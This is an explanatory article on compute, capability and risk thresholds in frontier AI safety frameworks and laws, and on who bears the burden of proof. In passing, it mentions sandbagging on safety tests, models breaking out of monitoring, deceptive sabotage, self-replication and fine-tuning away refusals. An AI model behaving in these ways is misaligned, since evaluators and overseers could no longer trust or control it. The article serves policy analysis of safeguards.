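# Compute, capability and risk thresholds in AI safety frameworks, and who has to prove that a model is safe

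## What thresholds, safety frameworks and burdens of proof are

The companies that build the most capable AI models, and the legislators who regulate them, have to decide which models need special care. Many use a threshold, which is a value or description fixed in advance that triggers a stated requirement when a model reaches it. The requirement may be a round of tests, a report to a government, stronger protection against theft, or a refusal to release the model. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to build a model, some on what the model can do, and some on how much risk of harm is too much. Whichever kind is used, the evidence about a new model is often thin. Rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses the argument when the evidence is inconclusive.

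### Frontier models and safety frameworks

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time. The definition in use since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 covers highly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that an earlier version read "today's most advanced models", and that without "today's" the frontier moves as models improve. Its examples of frontier models were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now.

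A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests frontier models for severe risks and how it responds to those risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve frameworks.

Most safety frameworks follow similar steps. The developer first writes down threat models, which are plausible ways a model could lead to a catastrophe, such as by helping a novice build a biological weapon or helping criminals automate attacks on a power grid. For each threat model, it identifies the abilities a model would need. It then tests its models for those abilities and tries to bring out their best performance with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts (called elicitation), because a weak test makes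 a model look safer than it is. When a model gets close to having those abilities, the developer adds safeguards, such as output filters, access limits and tighter security for the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run it. If the safeguards can't keep up with the model's abilities, the developer stops.

Fewer companies make the commitments later in that list. All twelve commit to safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions under which they would halt development.

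Much of this goes back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below the thresholds.

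The wording, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, leaves much to the signatories. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting where people use the model, so long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached them. It may continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds, so the company judges its own evidence. The pledge is also voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner, welcomed it in the press release and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

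Four more companies joined later. The December 2025 list includes ten of the original sixteen, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at the close of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation.

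### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a cutoff measured in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations and classes general-purpose models above it as posing "systemic risk".

A capability threshold is a line stated as something a model can do or help a person do. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a line called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. Each part of that sentence does some work. The novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, the threat has to be one that already exists, and the help counts only in so far as it goes beyond the tools available in 2021. A later baseline would make the same model look less dangerous,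 because by then the novice had other AI models to turn to. (The name for a comparison of this sort is marginal risk: the risk a model adds to what already exists.)

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a given severity. The standard example comes from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketched a possible counterpart for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They did not give values for X and Y, and in 2024 they knew of no frontier company that appeared to have a clear limit of this kind.

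Threshold names are unreliable, so it is safer to classify a threshold by its units. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had "risk thresholds" that described capabilities. Meta's framework has a "critical risk threshold", which a model reaches if it would uniquely enable one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. Some people count this as a separate, outcome-based type.

Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Compute serves as a proxy because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, acknowledges in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms can achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

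Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk, because risk depends on how many people would misuse a model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Suppose that two developers use the same amount of compute to train identical models, each able to talk a beginner through making a toxin. One developer offers its model to vetted laboratories and monitors what they ask, while the other publishes the weights on the internet. The second model clearly poses more risk, even though its capability is the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) criticizes capability thresholds for this reason, arguing that they mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely or unlikely.

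Capability is closer than compute to what people care about, and risk is closer still, but each is also harder to measure than the one before. A developer can forecast training compute before training begins. It can test capabilities only once there is something to test, and the tests may understate them. Estimates of risk are even less reliable, because frontier AI has no equivalent of aviation's long record of flights and well-understood failures. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat compute as an initial filter, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk as the ideal measure, which nobody can yet rely on.

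### Looking, protecting and forbidding

A threshold can select models for scrutiny, trigger safeguards, or forbid training or release. Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from people who have different functions in mind.

Take the common complaint that training compute is a poor proxy for risk. Against a ban on every model above some number of operations, the complaint is close to decisive, because the ban would catch harmless models and nothing would correct the mistake. Against a rule that developers must *test* every model above that number, it is much weaker. The number then only has to show where to look, and the tests clear the harmless models afterwards. (They do nothing about dangerous models below the line, which nobody tests.)

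*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Respondents widely agreed that compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Support for using them as a filter for further scrutiny was lower in the private sector, where ratings averaged -0.17, than outside it, where they averaged 0.79. Whether capability thresholds should decide if a developer pauses development was among the most divisive of the 98 statements. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and the paper warns that the questionnaire may have suggested that they are.

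The jobs also overlap. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. These levels usually work as triggers for safeguards, but if nobody knows how to build adequate ones, the requirement amounts to a ban for now. The Seoul pledge explicitly covers this case. Some experts also want stricter limits, often called red lines, that would forbid a capability regardless of safeguards.

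### Who has to prove what

Suppose Anna sues Ben for $500. She says she lent it to him, and he says it was a gift. Anna, as the plaintiff, has the burden of proof, which lawyers divide into two duties.

The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that if nobody brings any, the party with this burden loses. The burden of persuasion determines "which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced", as the US Supreme Court put it in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), quoted by the legal publisher vLex. If the judge finds Anna and Ben equally believable, Ben keeps the money because Anna has the burden of persuasion.

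The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. For Anna it is the preponderance of the evidence, which means her story has to be more likely than not. A prosecutor who charged Ben with stealing the same $500 would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Addington v. Texas* (1979, available from Justia), where it said that a standard of proof serves "to allocate the risk of error". In a dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes nearly all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free. In *Addington*, Texas wanted to confine a man in a mental hospital indefinitely, and psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. The Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the civil and criminal ones, partly because it doubted that a state could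 ever prove future dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. Claims about what an AI model will do once millions of people have it are also forecasts, and if no forecast can meet the standard of proof, whoever bears the burden will always lose.

The burden of proof can shift even when the evidence stays the same. In the *Greenwich Collieries* case of 1994, Justice O'Connor described a rule that the US Department of Labor applied to claims for black lung benefits, under which the claimant, rather than the party opposing the claim, won when the evidence was evenly balanced.

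The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, which may often be the case with AI. A company may be allowed to release a model unless an authority shows that it is dangerous, or it may have to hold the model back until it has shown that the model is safe enough. These two rules lead to the same decision for a well-understood model, but to opposite decisions for a new model with ambiguous test results. A developer that has the burden might try to meet it by ruling out a capability, which means presenting evidence that the model has not reached the threshold, or by offering a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A law can also tie the burden to a threshold through a rebuttable presumption, which treats a model that crosses the threshold as dangerous unless the developer shows otherwise.

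### False alarms and misses

Any threshold can produce false alarms, where a harmless model falls above the line, and misses, where a dangerous model falls below it. A participant in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey by Schuett and colleagues said that a compute threshold set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny each year, while one set too high would become "a decorative measure". Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both at once requires a better measurement.

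The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on what requirement the threshold triggers. Let *p* be the probability that a given model is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous model goes unchecked, and *C* the cost of imposing the requirement on a harmless model. If the requirement would avert the harm, imposing it is worthwhile on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). When *C* equals *H*, the cutoff is one half, which is Anna's standard of proof. If the requirement is a round of tests that costs a thousandth of the harm, the cutoff is about 0.1%. If it is a ban that would cost society half as much as the harm, the cutoff is one third.

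Nobody has reliable values of *p* and *H* for frontier models, so the formula cannot determine where to set a threshold. It does suggest that a threshold for selecting models to test can be set low, even if it catches many harmless ones, but that a threshold for banning models needs much stronger evidence.

### Five positions

Some people in the debate favor a training compute threshold because the developer knows the figure early and outsiders can verify it. Others rely mainly on measured capabilities, which are closer to the harm and can indicate which safeguards a model needs. A third group wants companies or regulators to state in numbers how much risk is tolerable, since without that it is hard to tell whether the compute and capability thresholds are in the right place. These positions are compatible, and Koessler and colleagues come close to holding all three. They would use compute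 to pick out models, capabilities to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds, but they would not let a risk estimate alone decide.

The other two positions are harder to reconcile. Under the first, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should have to show that the model is safe, and should not release it if the evidence is inconclusive. The second is that no fixed number should impose this burden, because models, tests and conditions change, and that people should instead weigh all the evidence about the particular model. On stricter versions of the second position, whoever wants a restriction has to justify it, so a model with inconclusive test results may be released.

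## The case for a line drawn in training compute

A regulator who wants developers to test dangerous models has to say which models to test, often before anyone knows what those models can do. Supporters of compute thresholds argue that training compute is the best measure available that early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this argument at length. It calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and proposes using it mainly to select models for closer scrutiny.

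### Counting the operations

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusting the model's parameters so that its predictions improve. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

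Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13). That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half of California's threshold of 10^26, so the model would count as a systemic risk under EU law and fall outside California's frontier law.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training the model above would take 10,000 of these chips about twenty weeks at full speed, or forty weeks at half speed, which the Commission assumes in its own examples.

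The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. For this model, that allows any estimate from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, which changes neither answer. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little, because the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth.

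### Why supporters choose compute

The strongest argument for using compute is that companies can estimate it before training starts. They already do so for large runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of money. A government can therefore require tight security during training, when a thief could already steal the weights. Guidelines on EU law tell developers to estimate their compute before the main run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line. A developer whose estimate falls below the line has to keep tracking the total.

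Compute is also easy to measure, and outsiders can check it. A cloud company knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. Compute is harder to game than benchmarks, since a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable, whereas training with less compute and the same algorithms generally produces a worse model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is a fair answer to the charge that developers will cheat, but it doesn't help a regulator once a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold.

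Cost keeps the number of affected companies small. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they describe as rather optimistic, and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. At those rates, our 405-billion-parameter model would cost about $27 million. Few universities or start-ups could pay that, so a threshold at this level mostly spares them the paperwork.

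A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to risk, and that link has three steps. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more things and because more people rely on them. Each step is only approximate. Larger models did worse on some tasks, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly, and capability is only a partial guide to risk.

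### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler respond to this looseness by proposing that cruder measures trigger less strict requirements. A crude measure should trigger only inexpensive, preliminary requirements, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A compute threshold can also trigger a few precautions immediately, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

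Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. That threshold can work as a filter without marking the exact point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

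A critic of the filter argument would need to show that compute misses too many dangerous models, or that a better measure is available just as early. Heim and Koessler considered three alternatives (risk estimates, capability tests and numbers of users) and concluded that none could yet serve as a filter at that stage. They concede that compute will become a worse filter if scaling laws stop holding or if the main training run comes to matter less. Whether compute has already become a worse filter is an empirical question.

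The EU has a partial remedy for models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can designate one as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but someone has to notice the model first.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 come from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the figure of 10^26 into US policy. According to Heim and Koessler, the order required companies to tell the government about models above that line, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same number into state law.

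The EU's line is ten times lower. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its training compute is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations, though the developer may contest this. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the line was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing at the time.

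If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they grow tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold set near the frontier doesn't stay there for long. The law therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold.

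California's governor signed *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of such models must publish a transparency report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have further duties.

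New York adopted nearly the same definitions after first passing different ones. In the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). That version defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

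The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) trace the resulting amendment from its introduction on 6 January 2026 to its passage by the second chamber on 11 March. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes its definition, which covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a small gap, since developers mostly train with floating-point arithmetic today but might not always. The final law drops the spending tests and defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

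### Why add a revenue test?

The most likely reason for adding a revenue test is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that costs $70 million today will cost about $7 million in seven years. A fixed compute threshold would then cover small companies and perhaps universities, and regulators would have many more developers to supervise. A revenue test limits the heavier duties to companies that can afford the staff for them, while smaller developers above the compute threshold still have to publish basic information.

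New York's spending tests would have drifted in the opposite direction, exempting larger and larger models as chips improved. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, and it would buy twice as many two years later. New York also wanted to match California's regulation, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' revenue tests as identical.

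A revenue test is flawed because it measures the company rather than the model. A start-up with $100 million in sales and several billion dollars from investors could train the most capable model in the world and remain in the lower tier. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows quickly enters the upper tier late. It does at least count affiliates, which stops a large company from avoiding the upper tier by training its model in a small subsidiary.

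### What the EU counts, and what happens when someone modifies a model

The simple formula covers one training run, but developers now do many other things to improve a model. The Commission says they should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. This includes compute used for the main run, for later fine-tuning, and to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, it has to count the compute used to train each one.

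Several things don't count:

- tests and red-teaming, which measure the model without improving it
- experiments that help only because the staff learn from them
- synthetic data that anyone can obtain
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training
- the training of a "parent" model from which the developer distills a new one, by teaching the new model to imitate it

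The last exclusion could matter a great deal. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model and another 5 × 10^24 to distill it into a small one, including generating the training examples. The small model is below the EU threshold even if it has much of the large one's ability. This weakens the claim that developers can't reduce their compute without losing capability.

Heim and Koessler would count even less compute than the Commission does. They recommend measuring only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that run and because developers fine-tune models so often that measuring each time would be a burden. In the data they had in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. At those levels, the two methods give almost the same total. The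 totals diverge if developers shift more of their computing to the later stages, and the Commission's broader count would then better reflect how much work went into the model.

When a developer continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so the new compute counts toward the total. An outsider who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, which under the guidelines means that it used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the outsider can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations. If a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold, the modified model is presumed to be a systemic risk as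 well.

The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed number, people who modified large models would have crossed the line after adding much less data than people who modified small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold at present, and the typical fine-tuning run in Heim and Koessler's data falls far short of it. Someone could use 1% of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the threshold would not apply to them.

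The test is only "indicative", however, of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission has some room to consider more than compute. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

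## The case for lines drawn in measured capabilities

A small model distilled from a large one can fall below every compute threshold and still be able to help someone build a weapon. A capability threshold can cover that model because it depends on what the model can do. It can also exempt a large model that is harmless, though the developer has to wait for test results to know whether the model is exempt.

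### If a model can do X

Most capability thresholds have an if-then form: if a model has a given capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before taking a given step. Under OpenAI's rule for biology and chemistry, for example, if a model can give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, OpenAI must have a set of protections against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company.

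The Frontier Model Forum argues that this design keeps developers from investing in safeguards too early or adding them too late. Filters block some legitimate questions from biologists, and access checks slow customers down. A developer whose model can't help anyone make a toxin gains little from either safeguard. In the earlier formula, a test changes *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, so the developer adds safeguards mainly when *p* is high.

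The saving is limited because a developer has to test harmless models too, and some safeguards take so long to build that work on them has to start before a model crosses the line. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research and security by the time a model reaches the top level for AI that improves AI, so it wants to have made significant progress on them by the level below.

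The if-then form also lets people agree on a response even if they disagree about timing. Suppose one adviser expects AI to be able to design new pathogens next year and another expects it in 2050. They will probably never agree on whether to restrict today's models, but both could accept a rule that requires strong safeguards once a model has that ability. The skeptic expects the rule to impose almost no burden for decades, while the worried adviser expects it to apply just in time. They need to define the ability carefully, though. If they write only "dangerous biological capability", they will end up arguing about whether a model has crossed the line.

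Developers choose capability thresholds by working backwards from the harm. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tools must not already make the harm possible, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

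OpenAI's remaining condition is that tests can measure the capability. That is sensible for a rule based on tests, but it can leave out dangers that are hard to measure. OpenAI lists some of these separately for further research, including sandbagging, where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

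OpenAI sets two capability levels in each of three areas. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of harm significantly easier, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
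| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger attack campaigns, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

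OpenAI's requirements depend on the capability area as well as the level. A model rated High in biology needs strong security, plus safeguards against misuse before external release. A model rated High in cyber also needs safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) before large-scale use inside the company, because it might break out of the systems that confine and monitor it. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. A compute threshold couldn't make these distinctions, since the same number of operations might produce a model that is strong in one area and weak in another.

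In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for Critical models, and it said it would halt further development until it had. Critics saw the same gap at the lower level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally give no "level of assurance", so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing cyber threshold to classify Astra as the company's first Critical model. A separate legal compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May left the framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

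Rewriting the thresholds could improve them, since nobody in 2023 could foresee what models would do in 2026. But an if-then rule is useful partly because the company chooses its response before it has a valuable product waiting for release. If the company changes the rule just as a model reaches the threshold, it loses some of that benefit.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Some cover misuse involving cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Others cover AI that accelerates machine-learning research, which could make every other AI risk harder for society to manage. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, adds tracked capability levels in some areas for risks that are significant but less severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*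 (October 2026) assesses that model against both kinds of level.

Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, because a model might improve a lot between full assessments. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 70 on some test, and models typically gain 10 points between assessments. An alert at 60 would leave just enough room. If models started gaining 20 points, Google would have to lower the alert threshold to 50 or test more often. Google may also raise the threshold if it finds that a model is still far from the critical level. That could correct an overcautious guess, but it could also become a convenient way to avoid triggering an alert.

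Reaching a critical level doesn't automatically stop development. For a misuse level, Google requires safeguards on the model's use only before external release, so internal use and further training can continue without them. For the machine-learning research levels, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use. In every case, Google must judge that the weights are secure enough, but it can meet that condition by matching the security others give similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

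*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April update raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. OpenAI's Critical level still has the stricter consequence, since it can halt training before a product exists.

### Anthropic's thresholds in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version that year. It has four main thresholds.

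Two capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as science undergraduates, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one, which concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

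Another threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act independently and deceptively. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The same model might fall outside this threshold when it answers cooking questions but within it when it helps train its successor inside an AI company. Anthropic's threshold includes some of a model's circumstances, which partly answers the complaint by Ziosi and colleagues that capability thresholds neglect them.

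The fourth threshold covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research.

The "then" part of Anthropic's rules has two versions, one for what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and one for what it recommends for the whole industry. At the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to the most likely routes to new weapons and to advise policymakers on detecting them. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter, and says each developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophes from such weapons significantly more likely. That would probably require security around the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization.

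Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry version unilaterally, because its rivals might carry on without similar protections. That may be true, but it weakens the case for the threshold. Supporters say that crossing a capability line triggers safeguards that match the danger, but Anthropic promises less than it believes the danger calls for.

These definitions also keep changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons since the previous report. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a TechCrunch report that the company was considering revising the policy again.

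### What doubling the rate of progress means

Few of these thresholds include a number that could be used to determine whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI gives one such number across its six levels, and Anthropic gives one across its four thresholds, apart from rough figures such as the "hundreds" of specialists. Both numbers concern AI research, probably because a company can see how fast its own models are improving but can't watch a thousand novices try to build a weapon. Google DeepMind says it can use evidence of its own progress to judge its research thresholds because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does.

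A developer can cross Anthropic's research threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

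Anthropic defines double the rate as making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9. A second ordinary year would multiply the total by 9 again. Doubling the rate therefore means

9 × 9 = 81

in a single year. It is tempting to double 9 and get 18, but an 18-fold scale-up is only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

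If the baseline, the ordinary yearly scale-up, is *b*, the threshold is *b*², so squaring magnifies any error in the baseline. A baseline of 8 would give a threshold of 64, and a baseline of 10 would give 100. A company that measured an 81-fold scale-up would be well past the first threshold but short of the second.

That sensitivity matters because the real figures have been close to the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. With a baseline of 9, a factor of 1.97 would be a scale-up of about 76. In November, according to Zinner, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A threshold that includes expectations can give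 earlier warning but is harder for outsiders to check.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher. Its Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, at which an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. If that pace lasted a year, it would mean a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000, on Anthropic's example baseline. This comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines. The gap makes some sense because reaching OpenAI's threshold can halt development, so a false alarm could stop work needlessly, while reaching Anthropic's leads to more security, monitoring and reporting.

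### xAI's benchmark cutoff

xAI's 2025 framework used a simpler number. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company would deploy a system only if it had a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. This rate measures a tendency rather than a capability, but it serves as a trigger in the same way.

A number like this is easy for outsiders to check. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out in a later addition that, a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the model posed little risk because it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was meant for writing code. Anyone could still see that the model had failed the test, which is rarely possible when a threshold depends on words like "meaningful"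 or "significant".

According to the critique, the MASK test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The cutoff of one half is hard to defend either way, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

The 50% cutoff may no longer apply. In December, xAI issued a new version that it said complied with California's law (xAI, 2025), and it later replaced that version with another, effective 30 June (xAI, 2026).

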